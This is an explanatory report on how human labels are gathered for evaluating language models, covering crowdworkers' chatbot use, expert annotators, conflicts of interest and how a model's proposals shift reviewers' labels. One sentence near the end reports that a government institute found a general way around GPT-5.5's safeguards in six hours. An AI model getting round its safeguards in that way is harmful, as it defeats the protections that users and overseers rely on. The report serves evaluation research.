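| Weighted vote, without barred workers but with GPT-4 as an extra voter | 87.5% |

These results date from September 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 narrowly beat a carefully run crowd and cost $122. Combining the two did better than either alone because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 at the other categories. But the 87.5% is the best result from many combinations, and the researchers needed the expert's labels to identify it. Only two of the eight ways of combining the votes beat GPT-4 alone. Adding GPT-4 to a plain majority vote gave 58.3%, so an evaluator who chose that method would have done far better using GPT-4 alone.

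Later work has been less favourable to crowds. Kasner and colleagues concluded that language models made errors at about the same rate as their screened crowdworkers, and one of the better models cost $3.60 per 1,000 texts, compared with $500 for the crowd. Nakamura and colleagues' results on political texts are also less favourable to crowds. It is less clear whether adding crowd labels to a current model's labels would still improve them, because that depends on the crowd being better at some part of the task.

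### When crowdworkers ask a chatbot

When a worker pastes an item into ChatGPT and submits its verdict, the dataset records the label as independent. It is at best a model's label that the worker reviewed, and if the worker did not think about it, it is a copy of the model's output. An evaluator who tests an LLM judge against such labels is partly comparing one model with another, and mistakes that the two models share will count as correct. Majority voting offers little protection, because if three of five workers accept the same chatbot's answer, that answer becomes the majority label.

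The first estimates suggested that crowdworkers often used language models to do their tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The estimate relied on a classifier trained to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The sample was only 46 summaries, and the researchers had picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up a month later with 168 Prolific workers, put the figure at about a third.

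Sehgal and colleagues have since measured directly how often crowdworkers use ChatGPT for their tasks. Their 408 workers, all regular ChatGPT users, donated their chat histories, which the researchers matched to the times of 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the researchers detected no rise over the period. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate on Prolific could be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. It could also be higher, because three-quarters of the sample also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect.

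Data quality can be much worse on some platforms than on others. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, accepting only workers with approval rates above 98%. It flagged 8% of the Prolific workers and 84% of the MTurk workers because they admitted using a language model or their copying and pasting suggested it. Some of the MTurk workers may have carelessly ticked "yes" when asked whether they had used one, but careless workers' labels would be unreliable too.

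These rates affect majority voting very differently. If assistance were spread at random, three or more of five labels would be assisted on about one item in 100,000 at a rate of 1%, and on about 97% of items at a rate of 84%.

Software agents that complete whole tasks without a person are a separate threat, and estimates of how common they are conflict. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably did not write, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.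 The two studies used different tests, but both found large differences between suppliers.

Most of this evidence concerns surveys and written answers, but crowdworkers who label a model's output often just click a button. He et al. thought their workers had little reason to cheat, because copying a segment into ChatGPT would take longer than labelling it. That may be true of very quick judgments, but it isn't true of labelling in general. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal et al. found, 53% included help with a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer.

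### What deters chatbot use

The easiest countermeasure is to ask workers not to use AI. In the 2023 follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues did this and also showed the text as an image so that workers could not copy it. Estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. Xu and Malkin also asked workers on Prolific not to use AI, and the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, a difference small enough to be chance.

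When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on MTurk, at least 27% of workers still appeared to use a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

It is also difficult to detect when workers use language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models, and 28 of the 44 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Xu and Malkin's results suggest that this sign is unreliable, because the workers they flagged took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), though this difference too could be due to chance.

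Pasting is a better clue for written answers, but a worker who reads a chatbot's verdict and clicks "accept" pastes nothing. Prolific's check for AI-written answers, released in May 2025, covers only free text. In February 2026 the company added a check for automated agents that works on every type of question. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that it was 100% accurate in internal testing. Since the check looks for non-human behaviour, it probably would not catch a person who consults a chatbot in another window.

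Workers also risk little by using AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, clients paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. Clients who had explicitly forbidden AI paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions on which they had made a payment decision.

Vetting workers across many tasks looks more promising than inspecting single answers, because a few people do most of it. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate in Sehgal and colleagues' sample would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the people who gave good data to the main one. Like the qualification tests that evaluators already use, this has the drawback of paying many people whose labels the evaluator will never use.

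### Where crowds are still useful

Crowdworkers can produce far more labels than experts can. In He and colleagues' study, they produced nearly 32,000 labels within a day in each of four batches. Models are now even faster and cheaper, so volume and speed are reasons to choose a crowd over experts, but seldom over a model.

The variety of people in a crowd is harder to replace. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes crowds as valuable because their members perceive and judge language in many different ways. Text from language models is more uniform. When Xu and Malkin asked workers whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected of using a language model named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153. Those 153 most often chose someone they knew, such as a friend or a relative who had died.

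Variety among crowdworkers matters most when an evaluation measures ordinary users' reactions, such as whether they find a reply clear or which of two replies they prefer. If the workers resemble the users, their answers are direct observations of those reactions, and the spread of answers is part of the result.

A chatbot's opinion is of little use in an evaluation that collects people's preferences, and Velutharambath and colleagues advise restricting AI use when a study measures attitudes or personal experience. Yet in Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of assisted submissions included ChatGPT's answer to a question about the worker's own attitudes, preferences, experiences or evaluations. Evaluators who collect preferences therefore have particular reason to vet their workers for chatbot use, even though a preference has no correct answer to check it against.

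## What do domain experts and in-house staff add, and what limits them?

Experts can catch errors that crowdworkers would miss even by majority vote. Domain experts, such as physicians, know whether an answer in their field is correct, while in-house staff who built the product know who will read the answer and what it should achieve. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, and experts of either kind are scarce and often disagree.

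### Knowing the subject and knowing the purpose

Suppose the user of an app for patients asks the earlier question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, and the model replies that an occasional dose is fine. A product manager without medical training may accept this reply because it is short, polite and to the point. A physician would want to know which tablets the person takes, because ibuprofen can injure the kidneys of someone taking both an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, two common kinds of blood-pressure drug.

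Another reply might describe that interaction accurately and recommend monitoring kidney function. The physician may accept it because nothing in it is false or missing, but the product manager should reject it because patients can't monitor their own kidney function. The app is meant to give patients their next step, which here is to ask a pharmacist before taking anything.

An evaluator can sometimes hire people who have both kinds of knowledge. In *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, Hamel Husain, a consultant who teaches AI evaluation, gives the example of AnkiHub, a company that makes study tools. It hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate a system that looks up medical content. Such students know much of the medicine and also what a student needs from an answer.

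Language models have some subject knowledge. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. When prompted for a direct answer, four of the models matched the experts' agreed labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. In law, GPT-4o matched 84.5% of the labels in one dataset and 44.5% in another. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the averages probably understate what models can do now. But results varied so much within law that it is still worth testing a model on the labelling task itself, regardless of its scores in professional exams.

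### Physicians who write criteria and professionals who compare work

For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

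For the ibuprofen question, a physician might give 7 points for warning about the kidneys, 5 for asking which tablets the person takes, and −8 for saying that any dose is safe. A reply that gives the warning but doesn't ask about the tablets earns 7 of 12 points, or 58%.

The physicians' work is reusable, because the same criteria can score any number of new models. Arora and colleagues also compared the grading model's judgements with physicians' and found that the two agreed about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That comparison used 34 criteria that physicians had jointly endorsed, so it is weaker evidence about the thousands that each apply to only one conversation. It also tests only judgements of whether a reply meets a criterion. If the physician forgot to write a criterion about kidneys, even a perfect grader would not penalise a reply that failed to mention them.

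In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead asked professionals for an overall verdict. Experts from 44 occupations based the benchmark's 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, on their own work. They needed at least four years in their occupation, had 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task went through at least three human reviews.

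Experts then graded a subset of 220 tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation received the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by a professional and some by models. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. An automated grader that OpenAI trained for the purpose agreed with the experts on 66%.

The five-point gap is proportionally larger once chance agreement is subtracted. If experts seldom declared a tie, random judgments would agree about half of the time. Agreement between experts would then be 21 points above chance, and the grader's agreement with experts 16 points, about three-quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts and still recommend human grading.

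A second group of experts re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they thought the model's work was better than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing pieces bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, meaning dangerous or harmful if someone used them. A record of only wins and losses would count a slightly weaker report and a wrong diagnosis as equal losses.

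These professionals judged style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and excelled in particular at appearance, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. Someone choosing a model to check calculations might reasonably rank GPT-5 above Claude. Subject experts can't settle how much layout should count, because that depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

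### The price of an expert's attention

An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, about 27% of the 404 minutes a professional took to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues value a review at $86, or about $47 an hour, based on median wages in each occupation. They think this is probably too low because they recruited unusually experienced people. Kasner and colleagues put the cost of crowd annotation at about 50 cents per text, though their texts were far shorter.

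Testing one model on GDPval takes 1,980 of these comparisons, because Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs for each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output. Even at an hour each, which is less than the average, the comparisons would take about a working year of expert time and cost more than $90,000 per model. A developer who compares new versions every week could not work this way, though ranking several models in one sitting would reduce the total.

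Developers publish little about what they pay experts. *GDPval* describes its experts only as "well compensated". *Thomson* includes experts' pay in a total development cost of about $40 million but does not list it separately.

Some questions also have few qualified judges, so a larger budget can't always buy more expert hours. A hospital that wants to evaluate answers about a rare disease may find only a handful of specialists, all busy with patients. Evaluators usually ask such experts for criteria, as HealthBench did, or send them only the hardest items. Husain suggests asking an expert to think aloud while reviewing a few outputs, which can reveal a lot in an hour. Colleagues can then write down the expert's reasons and apply them to other items.

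### When experienced researchers disagree

Experts do not always agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge proposals for experiments in their field. These proposals have no answer key because nobody has run the experiments.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. Baig and colleagues found that two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

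Baig and colleagues recorded later discussions between the researchers and used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
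| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The reasons in the third to sixth rows account for 37% of the disagreements. Clearer texts, clearer instructions and a second reading could remove many of these. Disagreements in the two largest categories are harder to remove, because two careful researchers can expect different results from the same experiment and no guideline can settle who is right.

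The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the others were close to chance.

Even the 60% is weak evidence that Fable 5 can judge proposals. If all 19 models had guessed independently on the 92 pairs, the chance of at least one scoring that high would have been more than one in three. The pairs also overlap, since they come from 50 proposals. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which came out later, were among the models that scored close to chance.

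The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores and the models did not. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues accepted that it would be fairer to say the models were compared with pairs of researchers who had talked. One commenter estimated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion.

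A low score on TASTE means that a model disagrees with experts, but the model isn't necessarily wrong. Baig and colleagues point to other studies that test judgment of research against experimental results. When an experiment can settle the question, its result is a better reference label than an expert's opinion.

### A procedure for raising agreement

Baig and colleagues raised agreement with a procedure that would suit many other kinds of expert labelling:

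1. Each expert judges the items alone, giving a score, brief reasons and a level of confidence (weak, medium or strong). In TASTE, this took 90 minutes for 15 proposals.
2. The four experts split into two pairs, and each pair discusses its disagreements. This took another 60 minutes.
3. Each expert revises the scores and the confidence level individually. The two members of a pair do not have to agree.
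4. The evaluator keeps only preferences that the expert holds with strong confidence and that rest on a gap of at least two points between the scores.
5. The evaluator compares the remaining preferences with those of the other pair, who took no part in the discussion.

The last step matters because people tend to agree after discussing their labels, whether or not the labels have improved. SummEval's experts also agreed more after seeing one another's scores, but no outside expert checked whether the new scores were better. When Tseng and colleagues had three language models discuss their labels, the models also reached near-perfect agreement within two rounds. Their accuracy rose too, but they sometimes settled on a wrong label even though one of them had started with the right one.

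The outside check gives a mixed verdict on discussion. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the other pair's:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. The improvement from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues report compares all preferences before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. Among confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, which could be chance with about 70 comparisons at each stage. Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons. When Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave many more pairs, the same requirement raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

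Individual scoring took about 54 researcher-hours and the discussions another 36. In those 36 hours, two or three more researchers could each have scored every proposal independently. Baig and colleagues did not test that alternative, so it isn't clear that discussion was the best use of the time. Recording confidence and filtering by score gap took almost no time.

A larger project can limit the extra hours by discussing only a sample. Four experts who go through the first three steps with 15 items spend ten hours in total, however many items the project has. They can then add what they learned to the guideline and label the remaining items individually. This should catch misreadings of the instructions before they affect the rest of the dataset, though it won't remove differences in what experts value.

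Filtering raises agreement mostly by removing items on which experts are unsure, and only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence. Removing uncertain items is reasonable when the goal is a set of clear cases for testing an LLM judge, but not when the goal is to find out how often a medical model gives bad advice, because the doubtful answers may include the dangerous ones. For that second goal, an evaluator should keep every item and report the uncertain ones separately.

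### One accountable expert or several

Husain thinks most teams should begin by appointing one in-house domain expert, rather than a panel, as a "benevolent dictator" with the final say on quality. This person sets a consistent standard and feels responsible for it.

Husain argues that someone who reads and labels a hundred failures begins to see why the system fails and how to fix it. If an outside firm does this work, the team gets the labels but little of that understanding. Outside annotators also lack knowledge that the expert has never written down, so they label superficially or argue about cases that an insider would find obvious. Husain therefore prefers a thorough review of 100 varied outputs to a quick pass over thousands. Outsiders can still handle mechanical checks, such as whether a text contains a valid email address, and tasks like translation that require skill but little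 knowledge of the product.

The case for several experts is that any one of them makes mistakes. If each comparison has a correct answer and two experts are each right with probability $p$, with independent errors, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If each item has two possible answers and experts do better than chance, GDPval's 71% agreement implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and that a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. TASTE's 53% agreement before discussion implies about 62% for one expert and 68% for a majority of three. In both cases, a team that relied on one expert would get many wrong labels and would have no disagreements between experts to help find them.

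The calculation does not apply if there is no correct answer. If one expert wants short replies and two want thorough ones, a majority vote will favour thorough replies only because of who happened to be on the panel. The organisation is entitled to choose what its product should be like, and a single person can apply that choice more consistently than a committee.

Husain's advice is therefore strongest for questions of purpose and weakest for questions of fact. If the sole expert has an outdated belief about ibuprofen, it will affect every relevant label and any LLM judge the team tunes to match those labels. The easiest protection is to have a second physician label a sample without seeing the first physician's labels or a model's, which might sway even an expert. The lead expert can also relabel a few items from scratch weeks later. Differences from the earlier labels reveal carelessness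 or a changed standard, but this check won't catch a misconception the expert still holds.

When a team needs several annotators, Husain recommends a repeated pilot like the one in *ShiJianBench*, with kappa as the measure of agreement. The accountable expert can still decide the cases that discussion doesn't settle.

Evaluations meant for outsiders need more than one expert. For example, a hospital deciding whether to buy a medical model has no particular reason to adopt the standards of one employee of the model's developer.

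### Criteria that change during labelling

Experts often can't state their criteria until they have seen the outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched practitioners grade model outputs and found that people needed criteria to grade but also worked out their criteria by grading. They called the resulting change in criteria *criteria drift*.

A physician labelling replies about ibuprofen might begin by accepting any that mention the risk to the kidneys. The fortieth reply mentions it in the last line of a long list of rare side effects, where few patients would notice. The physician rejects that reply and requires a prominent warning from then on. The new rule is better, but the first 39 labels were made under the old one.

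If those early replies came from the old version of a model and the later ones from the new version, the new version would appear worse even if only the physician's standard had changed. Mixing replies from both versions in random order prevents this error but doesn't make the labels consistent, so the physician should also recheck the early items after settling on a rule. The physician can identify those items by keeping dated versions of the guideline.

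Writing a criterion down may still not be enough. The instructions for TASTE told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models received the same instructions, but when both proposals responded to that question, they based 42% of their predictions on it, judging by their explanations. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on such pairs, of which there were only 18. Human annotators may misapply an instruction too, so worked examples are useful alongside the rule.

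Even with good reasons, changing criteria becomes a problem when the people changing them want a particular result. A team that relaxes a rule after seeing its model fail may have found a flaw in the rule or may be excusing the model. The safest course is to develop the criteria on one set of outputs, then use them unchanged to label a new set.

### Staff who grade their own product

In-house staff often know best what an evaluation should measure, but their employer benefits if the product scores well. They may also recognise the product's style, or have spent months fixing the fault they are now looking for. Even honest staff can bias the results by giving a familiar model the benefit of the doubt on borderline items.

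Removing model names only partly conceals which model wrote an output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them from the GDPval files but warn that experts might still have recognised the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A rival's model ranked first in OpenAI's own test, so any favouritism towards OpenAI's models was too weak to put them first.

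Domain experts can also have a stake in the result. GDPval asked professionals whether a machine could match work from their own occupation, and some may have been reluctant to conclude that it could. An organisation that tests models on its own work is in a similar position, even if it doesn't sell models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch's staff know better than any outsider what the organisation needs from that work, but they also have an interest in being hard to replace.

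Outsiders usually have to take a developer's evaluation on trust. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had raised some of its published figures for its Astra model and was still changing others after launch, though these changes may be honest corrections. Safety testing has a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the vulnerability, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

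A developer can limit the conflict of interest and still use its staff's knowledge by having staff write and explain the criteria and people outside the company apply them. Baig and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, recruited their ten researchers through a separate fellowship and an independent research centre. Where that is too expensive, outside experts can relabel a random sample that includes items the staff accepted, since leniency towards the product would show up in those items. The developer also has to let those experts publish what they find.

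## How far do labels move when annotators see the model's proposal first?

Because experts' time is scarce and crowdworkers' labels are uneven, many teams have a model label every item and ask people only to correct its mistakes. People agree with the model much more often when they correct its labels than when they label unaided. In one experiment, a majority of crowdworkers chose the same label as a language model for 40% of its proposals when working unaided, and for more than 80% when they saw the proposals first. If a team then scores the same model against the corrected labels, part of the score comes from the model's influence on those labels.

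It is harder to establish whether the corrected labels are also worse, and the evidence differs between tasks. When an evaluation compares many systems, their ranking seems to change less than their scores do, unless one of them proposed the labels.

### Early evidence from grammar

Having annotators correct a program's proposals is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the Penn Treebank project, which built a large collection of English text with grammatical annotation, had a program tag each word's part of speech and had people correct the tags. Tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting, produced twice as much disagreement between annotators, and had an error rate about 50% higher.

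*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) looked more closely at the errors that remain. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences without help and later corrected a program's tags for the same sentences. A program that was right on 96.4% of words supplied the tags for half of the sentences, and one that was right on 81.6% supplied the tags for the other half.

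| Annotator | Program | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy when correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Good | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate | Weak | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate | Good | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate | Weak | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with either program. The more accurate one did worse when correcting the weak program's tags and let through mistakes that Fort and Sagot considered obvious.

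The more accurate annotator made scattered mistakes when working unaided, but more systematic ones when correcting the good program's tags. These were typically past participles tagged as adjectives, a mistake the program often made. Meanwhile, chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators rose from 0.947 to 0.983.

An evaluation that scores the program against such labels counts the program's habitual mistakes as correct. Fort and Sagot's evidence is limited because it comes from two people who tagged only 25 sentences per program and had already tagged those sentences once. But later, larger experiments also found that annotators' labels moved towards the proposals.

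### Two hundred quotes about the pandemic

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran the most direct test with language models in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Crowdworkers from Prolific labelled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, ticking whichever of 20 themes applied, for example that family and friends had influenced a health decision. Five workers labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

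The conditions differed in what workers saw:

- In the control condition, they saw only the quote and the form.
- In the plain-text condition, a list headed "Suggested tags" followed the quote. The themes on it came from GPT-4.
- In the disclosure condition, the same list had the heading "Suggested tags from AI".
- In the highlighting condition, the form itself already had GPT-4's themes highlighted.

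Each worker took part in only one condition. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain-text condition with proposals from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They then ran the control and plain-text conditions on 200 quotes from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election.

The full paper gives the number of participants as 410, but the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350. Seven sets of 200 quotes, with five workers labelling each quote, make 7,000 annotations, which is what 350 people would produce if each labelled 20 quotes. Since some workers labelled fewer than 20, 410 is probably the number who took part.

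To measure how far the labels moved, the researchers calculated the share of the model's proposed themes that the crowd also chose. If $A$ is the set of themes that the model proposed for a quote and $H$ is the set that the crowd chose, the share is

$$R = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A|}$$

If GPT-4 proposed four themes and the crowd chose two of them plus one other, $R$ is 0.5. The table gives averages for the New York quotes, with the ranges covering the three ways of showing GPT-4's proposals:

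| Votes needed for a theme to count | Workers saw no proposals | Workers saw GPT-4's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Disclosing that the list came from an AI made little difference, since the results for all three presentations were close. Highlighting had its largest effect on unanimity. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's themes when the form highlighted them, compared with 8% in the control condition. The overlap at three votes was lower with Llama's proposals, at 65%.

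This shift could change what a reader concludes from the labels. In the control condition, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for decisions about vaccination, with four occurrences. When workers saw GPT-4's list, the theme occurred 19 times and tied for second. GPT-4's own count for the theme was 12, according to an appendix, so workers did not simply copy GPT-4, unless the two counts cover different quotes. Seeing the theme on the list may also have made them more likely to apply it elsewhere.

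The models' scores changed even more. Schroeder and colleagues calculated an F1 for each theme, using the crowd's majority labels as the reference, and averaged over the 20 themes:

| Model | Scored on labels from the control condition | Scored on reviews of its own proposals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns, so the entire rise comes from the change in reference labels. The rise was largest for some of the themes on which GPT-4 and the unaided crowd had agreed least. For "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For "discussion of post-pandemic future", its F1 was already 0.81 and did not rise.

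The proposals did not save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. Workers on the New York quotes took an average of 54 seconds per quote in the control condition and 66 to 79 seconds when they saw GPT-4's proposals. Part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked the assisted workers to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw proposals were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who did not. Agreement, annotator confidence and the model's score all rose, but all three can rise without the labels improving.

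A smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a paper on cheaper ways of classifying text with language models, found less movement. Two annotators corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 short texts, and agreed with the model and with each other on 70% to 80% of the labels. When they later labelled without seeing the model's output, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to reviewing the model's labels. This is weak evidence that proposals are harmless, because the annotators had already seen how the model applied the labels before they worked unaided, and their instructions didn't define the labels.

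### Better labels or only closer ones?

A label that moves towards a model's proposal may have become more accurate. With 20 themes to check, an unaided worker can easily miss one. Suppose a theme is present and each worker has a 40% chance of noticing it. A majority of five will then record it 32% of the time. If seeing the theme on a list raises each worker's chance to 80%, the majority will record it 94% of the time. Reminding workers of themes that are present could therefore produce a rise as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found.

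Models can catch things that people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt*, a model correctly flagged an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had missed.

The New York results cannot settle which explanation is right. GPT-4 and Llama each scored 0.79 against the reviewed versions of their own labels, though their labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62. Both sets of reviewed labels could still be close to the truth, because two models that are each right 79% of the time and never make the same mistake agree on about 0.79 × 0.79 = 62% of items. The comparison is rough, since F1 is not quite a percentage of items. The figures fit equally well with workers copying whatever they saw.

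A better test would score GPT-4 against the labels of workers who had reviewed Llama's proposals. If reviewing proposals leads workers to the correct labels, GPT-4 should score as well against these labels as against those of workers who reviewed its own proposals. Schroeder and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they released the labels needed to make it.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had already run such a test with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated the structure from scratch and another reviewed that annotation. Two more students reviewed the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The researchers assigned these roles at random for each sentence. All the students had months of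 training and experience, and reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation.

This produced three sets of reference labels. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser found both the right grammatical link and the right name for it:

| Reference labels | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of a person's annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Reviews of Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
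| Reviews of RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score equally well against labels that started from a person's annotation, but each scores higher than the other against labels that students produced by reviewing its output. The students' labels therefore depended on which parser's output they started from, so reviewing did not always lead them to the correct analysis.

For each sentence, a fifth student compared the versions without knowing where they came from. Where the versions differed, this student preferred the one that started from a person's analysis 57% to 64% of the time, so the proposals seem to have made the labels somewhat worse here. The damage came mainly from errors that only one parser made. The fifth student preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases when a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed, but in 52% to 58% when both parsers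 had proposed the same analysis.

These parsers were less accurate than the students. When the model is as good as its reviewers, the result could be different.

### A third opinion on citations

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, tested this with a stronger model. Its 2024 competition included systems that search for documents and then write an answer with citations. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's trained assessors on whether a cited passage gives full, partial or no support to the sentence that cites it.

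The assessors made 6,742 judgments from scratch on 22 topics and 4,165 judgments on 14 other topics after seeing GPT-4o's label. Their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label first.

The two conditions used different topics, so some of the 16-point gap could be because the 14 topics were easier. A different mix of labels does not explain the gap. Chance agreement, calculated from the published totals, is 34% in one condition and 35% in the other, so kappa also rises, from about 0.33 to 0.57.

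GPT-4o labelled a pair "full support" and the assessor labelled it "no support" in 5.9% of pairs when assessors worked from scratch and 6.3% when they reviewed GPT-4o's label. The overall fall in disagreement must therefore come from other combinations of labels, and Thakur and colleagues point to those involving "partial support". Assessors seem to have kept overruling GPT-4o when they thought it plainly wrong but accepted its label when they were in doubt.

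To find out whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right, Thakur and colleagues took 537 pairs on which the two disagreed, about 15 from each topic. Another person, the "independent judge", labelled these pairs from scratch.

| The independent judge agreed with | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

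Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The right-hand column shows cases in which an assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it. The independent judge rated these rejections wrong more often than right, so a reviewer's correction doesn't prove that the model made a mistake.

However, this evidence depends on one independent judge, who was more lenient than the assessors. The judge chose "full support" for half of the pairs, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47%. GPT-4o also tended to give higher grades than the assessors, so a lenient person would agree with it more often even if they read no more carefully. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it cannot show how often GPT-4o and the assessor made the same mistake.

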